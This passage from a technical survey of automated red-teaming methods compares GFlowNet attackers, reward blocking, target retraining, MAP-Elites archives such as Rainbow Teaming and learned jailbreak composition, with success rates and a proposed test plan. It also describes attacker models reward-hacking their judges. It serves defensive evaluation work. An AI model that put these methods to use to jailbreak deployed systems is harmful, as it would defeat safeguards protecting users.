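The second stage works partly because every stored prompt counts equally once it passes the thresholds, so small differences in score no longer matter. It also brings back attacks that the first attacker found early and later stopped writing. In the Llama-2 experiment, the store held 9,021 prompts, and the refitted attacker succeeded in 63% of attempts, with an average embedding distance of 0.68. If the target changes, a developer can rescore the stored prompts against the new target and repeat only this stage. But refitting can't bring back an attack that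 the first attacker never wrote.

These experiments used models that are now old, but in August 2026 Ozcam, Onen and colleagues repeated the method with newer small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma-3-4B, starting from an attacker fine-tuned on existing attacks. The success rate rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, though Ozcam and colleagues still considered the attacks too similar. Success and variety can therefore improve together, at least when the starting attacker is weak and fairly repetitive. The results also depended on the judge. With Llama Guard instead of Qwen3Guard, the English attacks were more varied but less successful, and the reverse was true of the Turkish ones.

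#### Removing the partition function

Trajectory balance learns *Z*, the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, as an extra parameter because it can't be computed directly. Errors in *Z* affect every update. If the estimate of log *Z* is too low by 3, the log-probability of every attack in the batch looks 3 units lower relative to its target than it is, so the update tends to raise the probability of whatever the attacker wrote. This effect cancels out on average over fresh samples, but in a single batch it adds noise and can favour attacks that are already too common. In a molecule-design test, Kwon and colleagues found that training failed to converge with an initial *Z* setting of 0 and began to converge only when they set it to 10.

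In May 2026, they proposed comparing attacks in pairs instead:

[log(*q*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₂)) − log(*R*(*x*₁)/*R*(*x*₂))]²

*Z* would divide both rewards equally, so it cancels. The loss depends only on whether the attacker writes *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the right ratio. Kwon and colleagues compare all the pairs in a batch, which adds little computation because the models don't have to run again. They skip pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. Two equally good attacks then affect each other only through comparisons with attacks that score differently.

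Kwon and colleagues also changed the reward. Their judge gave gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, which was enough to steer the attacker towards it. The usual defence multiplies the reward by the attack's probability under the starting model. Kwon and colleagues instead set the reward to zero if the average log-probability of the attack's least likely tokens is too low. The table shows how many groups of similar successful attacks each combination found.

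| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's score only | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the starting model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Zero if the whole text is too unlikely | 65 | 78 |
| Zero if the least likely tokens are too unlikely | 67 | 108 |

Skipping near-equal pairs raised the best result to 121. In the main experiment, which averaged results over three runs, the complete method found 134 groups and the earlier GFlowNet found about 18, with success rates of 93% and 94% respectively.

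Changing the reward seems to have mattered more than the pairwise loss, which the paper presents as its main idea. The new filter raised the count from 14 to 67 with trajectory balance unchanged, while the pairwise loss raised it only to 20 with the usual reward. A likely reason is that the usual reward is multiplied by the starting model's probability, which keeps rare kinds of attack rare even when they work as well as common ones. The filter treats all sufficiently fluent attacks alike, so two with the same score should get the same probability.

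Kwon and colleagues also trained targets on each method's attacks. A target trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 23% of the new attacker's attacks, while a target trained on the new attacker's attacks failed on only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's. The larger number of groups therefore isn't just a result of how they clustered the attacks.

#### Why a proportional target can miss failures

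A GFlowNet's ideal distribution gives every working attack some probability, but training measures the distance from that ideal only on attacks the attacker has written. Kwon and colleagues prove that their loss reaches zero only at the correct distribution, provided that the attacker gives every possible text some probability. Language models meet this condition, but, as in importance sampling, the probability of a text can be so small that training is unlikely ever to sample it.

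Suppose regions A and B should get equal shares of the attacks, but the attacker puts one attack in a million in B and the rest in A, correctly spread within each region. The log-ratio between the regions is wrong by 13.8, but the expected loss is only about 0.0004 because almost no pair includes an attack from B. An attacker that splits its attacks 60 to 40 has an expected loss of about 0.08, which is about 200 times higher, even though it covers both regions far better. A batch of 1,000 attacks from the first attacker has a 0.1% chance of containing one from B, and the loss is zero whenever it doesn't.

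A store of past attacks helps only after the first successful attack in B. Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and note that Lee and colleagues started their attacker from about 3,000 existing harmful prompts. Yun and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran the GFlowNet method. In their published samples, all of the method's prompts against one target were variations on finding out where someone lives.

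### Removing the reward for known failures

The most direct way to keep an attacker from returning to a rewarded failure is to remove the reward. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a component called Defender, which blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already found. Its other technique, Teamplay, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, so that they search different regions. Both reportedly made existing reinforcement learning attackers more effective and more diverse.

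Blocking requires a rule for deciding when two prompts are the same. If the rule covers only exact matches, the attacker can change a word and collect the reward again. If it covers everything with a similar embedding, it may also block a different failure on the same topic. Teamplay doesn't need such a rule, but two attackers can have very different distributions just because they use different wording or ask about different subjects.

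#### Retraining the target

In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues periodically train the target to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts then bring the attacker little reward, as do many new versions of them. Each time they reset the attacker, they also empty its store of recent attacks. They keep the successful prompts from every round in a separate pool and train a final attacker on all of them. The default is five rounds, after which variety stopped increasing.

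The method's large advantage over the ordinary GFlowNet in the cross-tests described earlier held on average across four small targets, with failure rates of 28% and 0.2%. Its prompts were slightly less successful on the original targets, where 89% worked, compared with 97% of the ordinary GFlowNet's. This may be partly because the attacker found its later prompts against a retrained target, whose weaknesses can differ from the original's. Retraining also improved attackers that used plain reinforcement learning or a novelty reward, so the benefit doesn't depend on GFlowNets.

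#### Why Tava's target updates only delayed narrowing

In Tava's experiments, updating the target delayed narrowing by about six passes but didn't prevent it. The two results are compatible because the methods differ in several ways.

After Tava's small updates to the target, more than half of the attacks still worked. Yun and colleagues made much stronger updates, training the target on the whole collection of successful prompts until the old attacks no longer earned a reward.

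Tava's attacker also continued training from its existing state, whereas Yun and colleagues reset theirs. In the earlier example, an attacker that had almost stopped writing translation attacks could take a long time to return to them, but a reset attacker would immediately write them half the time. But a reset also discards skill, and Bullwinkel and colleagues got a less safe target when they began co-training with an untrained attacker.

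Finally, the studies measured different kinds of variety. Tava compared attacks on the same request by one attacker at one moment. Yun and colleagues let their attackers choose their own topics and combined prompts from several attackers in the final collection. They measured variety by whether two prompts belong to different hazard categories, so their measure can rise even if every prompt uses the same tactic.

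No published comparison separates the effects of retraining the target and resetting the attacker. One useful test would be to run Tava's loop with much stronger target updates, with and without resets. Another would be to train five attackers from different random seeds against an unchanged target and pool their attacks. If that pool were nearly as varied as the one from *Active Attacks*, much of the benefit would come from resetting.

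### Cost, tuning and reward hacking

The methods that preserve more variety aren't necessarily slower. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Lee and colleagues' plain reinforcement learning took more than five days and the novelty version more than four. The GFlowNet took under two days, and refitting took another two hours. In *Active Attacks*, retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or 6%. That target had 1.5 billion parameters, and retraining a large model several times would take far longer. An outside tester who can only send prompts to the target can't retrain it, but can still use novelty rewards, GFlowNets or reward blocking.

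Most of the methods are sensitive to their settings. Beutel and colleagues report that results differed greatly between runs and that small changes to the reward affected them. The curiosity attacker in their comparison had an average success rate of 69% with a spread of 42 percentage points over three runs, so a single run is weak evidence about the method. A GFlowNet requires a balance between β and γ, because too much weight on the judge's score encourages the attacker to exploit the judge, while too much weight on naturalness leads to harmless prompts. Refitting and adjustable thresholds reduce the tuning, but the developer still has to choose the thresholds.

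All of these methods give the attacker new ways to earn reward without exposing a failure. Random text can look novel, for example, and fluency filters catch only the obvious cases. Training against a single fixed detector seems especially risky. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports more reward hacking when an attacker trained on one goal with one detector than when it trained on many goals, each with its own written grading criteria.

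Removing the reward for known failures has a less obvious version of this problem. Once the target resists the real attacks, the judge's false alarms are among the few things that still earn a reward, so the attacker ends up searching partly for the judge's mistakes. The example prompts published by Yun and colleagues, which cover six of the judge's eleven hazard categories, suggest that this happened. For three of their targets, the example in the specialised advice category is an ordinary question: how doctors treat tetanus, how to keep other people off a network, and what Spanish law says about attacking people.

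Counting such prompts as the target's failures makes the attacker look more varied than it is. Training on them may also teach the target to refuse harmless questions. Yun and colleagues checked that the retrained target kept its scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure unnecessary refusals. A developer using this method should have people check a sample of the attacker's successes from each round before training the target on them, especially in the later rounds.

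## Remedies that fix coverage from outside the reward

An attacker with a better reward still chooses which attacks to try. A developer can instead list in advance the kinds of attack a test must include, and reserve attempts for each kind however poorly it has performed so far. This stops common attacks from crowding out rarer ones on the list, but attacks that aren't on the list can still be crowded out.

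### How an archive works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, MAP-Elites, and tested it on problems such as designing soft robots. The user chooses the traits that define the archive, the grid described earlier, and a score to maximise, such as the judge's. The search then has five steps:

1. Write some random attacks, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its traits.
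2. Pick a filled cell at random and alter the attack stored there to make a new one.
3. Test the new attack and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it beats the attack already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Each attack competes only with others in its own cell. In the earlier example, translation attacks that work 20% of the time would keep their cells even though role-play attacks work 30% of the time, and the search would continue to build on both.

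Searching one cell can still help fill another, because altering an attack can produce one that belongs in a different cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching them separately. But attacks in different cells can therefore share an ancestor, as particles do. In one of Mouret and Clune's own examples, four final solutions picked at random all descended from the same starting solution. An archive therefore guarantees variety only in the traits that define its grid.

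### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The search chooses a cell before generating each new attack, favouring cells where the stored attack is weak. A language model then rewrites an attack from another cell to fit the chosen cell, and a judge compares the target's replies to the new and stored attacks. The attack that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

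After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. This is the share of cells whose best attack works, so it isn't comparable with a trained attacker's success rate over all attempts. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) also reports success as a share of archive entries.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested two simpler versions of their method. One wrote new prompts without using stored attacks, which is little more than setting a quota for each category and style. The other altered attacks only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method, so using stored attacks and exchanging them between cells both seem to help.

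Exchange also lets one attack spread across the grid. To limit this, the method discards new attacks whose wording is too close to their parent's, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because near-identical prompts filled many cells. The method doesn't check that a new attack has its assigned style, so a full grid could contain a single weakness under many labels.

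Another experiment shows that a test on stored attacks can overstate a model's safety. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse attacks from 12 archives, then tested it on attacks from three others. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a fresh search against the retrained model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The new failures had labels that the earlier archives had already covered, so filling a cell once doesn't uncover every failure in it.

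### Training attackers to fill a grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a grid to train attackers, not only to store prompts. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles. Four small attackers, all based on GPT-2, each receive a share of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives a target cell, and its reward is the product of three numbers: how harmful the reply is, the probability that the harm is of the assigned kind, and the probability that the attack has the assigned style. An attack that succeeds in the wrong cell therefore gets little reward. Each cell stores its own past attacks for the attackers to learn from.

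The table shows the percentage of cells filled. The last four rows are averages over five runs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned attacker, before reinforcement learning | 60 | 69 | 73 |
| The same, with the cell named in its instructions | 75 | 83 | 82 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40 | 66 | 46 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58 | 58 | 68 |
| GFlowNet | 74 | 75 | 80 |
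| Four attackers with assigned cells | 96 | 98 | 98 |

Plain reinforcement learning lowered coverage on all three targets, though only slightly on Llama. Naming the cell in the attacker's instructions raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points before any reinforcement learning, so part of the full method's advantage comes from just asking for each kind of attack.

A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a working attack, so the paper also adds up the harm scores of the best attack in each cell. Dividing the totals by all 154 cells, with empty cells counted as zero, gives averages of 0.61 to 0.85 for the four attackers and 0.50 to 0.66 for the GFlowNet. Some of the attacks in the extra cells were therefore harmful.

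The comparison favours the new method because the other attackers weren't trained to fill this grid, and because the same judges supplied both the rewards and the final scores. When a different model relabelled the attack styles, the method's totals fell by 2% to 10%, but it still came first on every target.

Using more than two attackers added little coverage on Gemma, where two filled 96% of the cells and four or eight filled 98%. In a separate test on smaller targets, several attackers without assigned cells covered more than a single GFlowNet attacker. Keeping a separate store for each cell raised coverage further, and so did assigning cells to attackers.

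### What coverage figures leave out

Low coverage may have little to do with the target. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a grid of six strategies, six encodings and six prompt lengths. The search tested 30 attacks per generation for up to 30 generations and filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%). Coverage stopped growing around generation 20. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because nothing with those traits exists or because the search failed to find an example. Many of Mitra's empty cells may have been impossible to fill, since the strategy's template and the encoding probably determine most of a prompt's length.

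Mitra scored replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The best attack scored 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy peaked at 0.4, meaning an ambiguous reply, so the search had little basis for choosing which attacks to build on. The scores also came from a list of refusal phrases, which misclassified about 12% of 50 sampled replies. A small search with such coarse scoring can't rule out stronger failures in Claude.

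Archives have also worked against newer models. *EvoFlint* (2026) stores strategies for attacks that span several messages. Its average success rate across four targets, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for the strongest earlier method it tested. The archive held 39 strategies by its fifth generation. The budget limited these runs, so longer ones might have covered more.

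*Manifold of Failure* (2026) shows why developers should count filled cells separately from cells with strong failures. It compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines an attack. On one target, PAIR filled 395 of 625 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but MAP-Elites found strong failures in 146 cells, compared with 73 for PAIR.

Even a correct count of repaired cells doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove this for any grid. Suppose repairs cover a fraction ρ of the cells and reduce the severity there to at most ε, without making other cells worse. If the worst unrepaired cell has severity *U*, the average severity is at most

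ρε + (1 − ρ)*U*

This bound falls as coverage rises, as long as ε is below *U*. But the worst failure can have severity *U* at any coverage below 100%. In their simulation with 576 cells, raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst severity unchanged at 0.95 of its original value. At 96% coverage, it was still 0.62 of that value. A stronger guarantee would require limits on how much severity can differ between similar attacks and on how far any possible attack can be from a tested one. Both limits are very hard to establish for free text.

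#### Failures with no cell

The grid's traits are fixed before the search starts. Mouret and Clune list this as a drawback of MAP-Elites, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method.

A search can even find a new kind of failure and then discard it. Suppose the only styles in the archive's grid are role play, slang and misspellings, and the search produces an attack that hides a request in a table. A labeller that has to choose one of the three might put it under role play. If the role-play attack already in that cell scores higher, the search discards the new one. The same thing happens when two different weaknesses belong in one cell and the archive keeps only the highest-scoring attack.

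Finer grids and more attacks per cell reduce this loss, but they spread the budget more thinly. An easier precaution is to log every successful attack, give the labeller an "other" category, and have people read the attacks placed in it. This can recover a failure that the search found by accident, but it doesn't direct the search toward similar failures.

### Learning to combine existing ingredients

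Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, start with material people have already produced: 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combined these at random. Zymet and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the combinations, while the attacker model that turns them into attacks stays fixed.

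In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations. For each one, the network estimates how likely an attack is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with the estimate as its mean and the uncertainty as its spread, and tries the combination with the highest score. Because the scores are random, a combination with an uncertain estimate can be chosen even if its estimate isn't the highest. The program then updates the network with the result and, if the attack succeeded, blocks that combination from further use.

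The developer can adjust how much the network explores. The table compares a cautious setting, which explores more, with an aggressive one over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B.

| Measure | Random combinations | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
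| Average similarity between them | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The cautious version found more successes than random choice and was almost as varied. The aggressive version found nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one, but they covered fewer requests and became more concentrated during the run. It still used many more tactics, so it narrowed mainly in what it asked for. All these successes depend on one judge, Llama Guard 2.

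Fresh random candidates didn't prevent this narrowing, because the network still chose among them and no trials were reserved for combinations with low predicted scores. The 5 million candidates in a run cover less than 1% of the 672 million possible pairs of a request and a tactic, so the network has to generalise from similar requests and tactics. It may therefore rarely choose an effective tactic that resembles others that failed.

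Against Llama-3.3-70B, using three tactics per attack instead of one raised the number of different requests among the aggressive version's successes from 1,900 to 2,725, but total successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711. The method makes good use of known tactics, but it depends on the attacker model to improvise any new ones.

### Quotas, restarts and separate attackers

A quota preserves variety only in the trait it applies to. Tava's attacker had a quota per goal, since it always wrote 16 attacks for each request, but nearly all the attacks still came to share one opening. Preserving a range of tactics requires a quota per tactic. The developer also has to check that the attacker follows the quota, since Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attackers mostly did not follow their assigned goals.

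Quotas make failed attempts more informative. If *n* independent attempts in a cell all fail, the success rate of such attempts is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about 2% after 150 failures. This limit applies only to the kind of attacks this attacker writes for the cell, so a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

Independent restarts help when chance decides which attacks take over. If each run is equally likely to settle on failure mode A or B, five runs have only a 3% chance of all missing B, but that rises to 77% if only 5% of runs settle on B. Tava's three early runs all came to favour hypothetical framing, so restarting from the same model may often lead to the same kind of attack. *Active Attacks* restarted its attacker with good results, but it also retrained the target each time.

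Attackers built from different models are less likely to share a bias. Keeping groups of attacks apart within a single search takes fewer resources, but it worked poorly in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026). They sorted prompts into "species" by similarity and usually made new prompts from parents in the same species. They tried four versions, with ten runs of 2,000 attacks each. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in all four, and more species didn't reliably make them more varied. In one version, the high-scoring prompts were mostly variants of a few starting topics. But species could merge, and the search sometimes combined parents from several species, so the experiment didn't test fully separate groups.

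### A standing share of outside prompts

A developer can also reserve part of every pass for prompts that the trained attacker didn't write. Suppose a frozen copy of the untrained attacker writes 10% of the 1,536 attacks in a pass. In the role-play and translation example, half of those 154 attacks would use translation, and about 15 would work. This number would stay the same however much the trained attacker narrowed.

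Real untrained attackers are often much weaker. Beutel and colleagues tested one that succeeded in only 1% of its jailbreak attempts, which would mean one or two successes per pass. Human-written prompts can add ideas that no model in the loop would produce, but the target's safety training may already include public collections of them.

Developers can use the outside prompts only as a check, or they can also add the successful ones to the attacker's training data. Adding them could bring back a tactic the attacker has lost. This is simple with fine-tuning, or with a GFlowNet, where the prompts can go into the store of past attacks. It is harder with GRPO, which assumes that the attacker wrote the attacks used to train it.

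No one seems to have published a test of a fixed outside share over a whole training run. The closest evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who used a fixed pool of examples and avoided measurable narrowing. But their attacker's weights never changed, so the result may not carry over to training.

### Sampling repairs and their red-teaming counterparts

The table matches four repairs from particle filters and importance sampling with their counterparts in red-teaming.

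| Sampling repair | Red-teaming counterpart | Evidence from attacker models | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified resampling | A quota for each goal or tactic | Tested as part of larger methods. Four attackers with assigned cells filled 96–98% of the grid in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Near-quotas without stored attacks did worse than the full method of Samvelyan and colleagues. | Missing categories, wrong labels, and variety lost within a category |
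| Islands | Separate attackers or populations | Partly tested, with mixed results. Several attackers covered more than one, but the species of Shelar and Desell didn't preserve variety. | Biases that all the attackers share |
| Defensive mixture | A standing share of prompts from people or an untrained attacker | No direct test. A fixed pool of examples avoided measurable narrowing in one early experiment. | Failures too rare for the outside prompts to reach |
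| Tempering | A softer reward, such as a GFlowNet's | Tested. GFlowNets filled 74–80% of the grid, compared with 58–68% for plain reinforcement learning, but they can be hard to tune. | Attacks the attacker never tries, and consistent errors by the judge |

Of these remedies, quotas and tempering are closest to the statistical methods they come from. A defensive mixture guarantees a cap on importance weights, so the guarantee applies here only if the developer calculates those weights. Otherwise, the samples from the outside source only improve the chance of finding a failure.

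### A proposed test plan

The following proposed plan is based on this evidence, but no one has tested the whole combination. It assumes a budget of 100,000 attacks and a target that the developer can retrain. The grid has 80 cells, each pairing one of ten kinds of harm with one of eight tactics.

| Part | Attacks | What the developer does |
|---|---:|---|
| Quotas | 12,000 | Make 150 attempts in each cell with an untrained attacker |
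| Trained attackers | 60,000 | Train three attackers, built from different models, on about 20,000 attacks each |
| Outside share | 10,000 | Run 6,000 attacks from untrained attackers and 4,000 from people, spread across the training period |
| Planted failures | 8,000 | Test one attacker on a copy of the target with planted failures, half before its training and half after |
| Fresh search | 10,000 | Attack the target again after repairing it |

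Quotas should come first because they show which cells are easy to break and give the trained attackers varied successes to build on. A person should confirm at least one success in a cell before the cell counts as a failure of the target. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 150 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one false success in a cell with no real failures. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, an automated judge accepted every attack in the archives, while human experts accepted only 80% to 94%.

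**Developers should train attackers in short runs.** In Tava's follow-up study, narrowing became clear between passes 10 and 19. At 1,536 attacks per pass, 20,000 attacks allow 13 passes. The developer should assign grid cells to half the attacks and let the attacker choose the rest freely, so that it can leave the grid. If one tactic makes up more than half of the free attacks, the developer should save the successful attacks and restart that attacker from its original model.

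**The outside share can help find blind spots.** Suppose the outside prompts expose 25 types of failure, and the trained attackers have found 20 of them. The attackers have then missed 20% of the types that the outside prompts can find, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 41% if the 25 types are like a random sample. Any type that doesn't fit the grid should get its own cell and some of the remaining budget.

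**Developers should search for new attacks after repairs.** Retesting with old attacks isn't enough, as the gap between 0.3% and 39% in the Rainbow Teaming experiment shows. The new search should include untrained attackers as well as trained ones, so that it doesn't start with the same biases as the first. For each cell, the developer should report the number of attempts and confirmed failures. If a cell had no failures, the developer should report an upper limit on the success rate instead of calling the cell safe.

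With only 10,000 attacks, training new attackers would leave too few for everything else. A developer could instead make 75 attempts in each cell with an existing attacker, use 2,000 outside prompts, and keep 2,000 attacks for the search after repairs. The share given to outside prompts has the least evidence behind it. After the first test, the developer should adjust that share by comparing how many new types of failure the outside prompts and the trained attackers each produced per 1,000 attacks.
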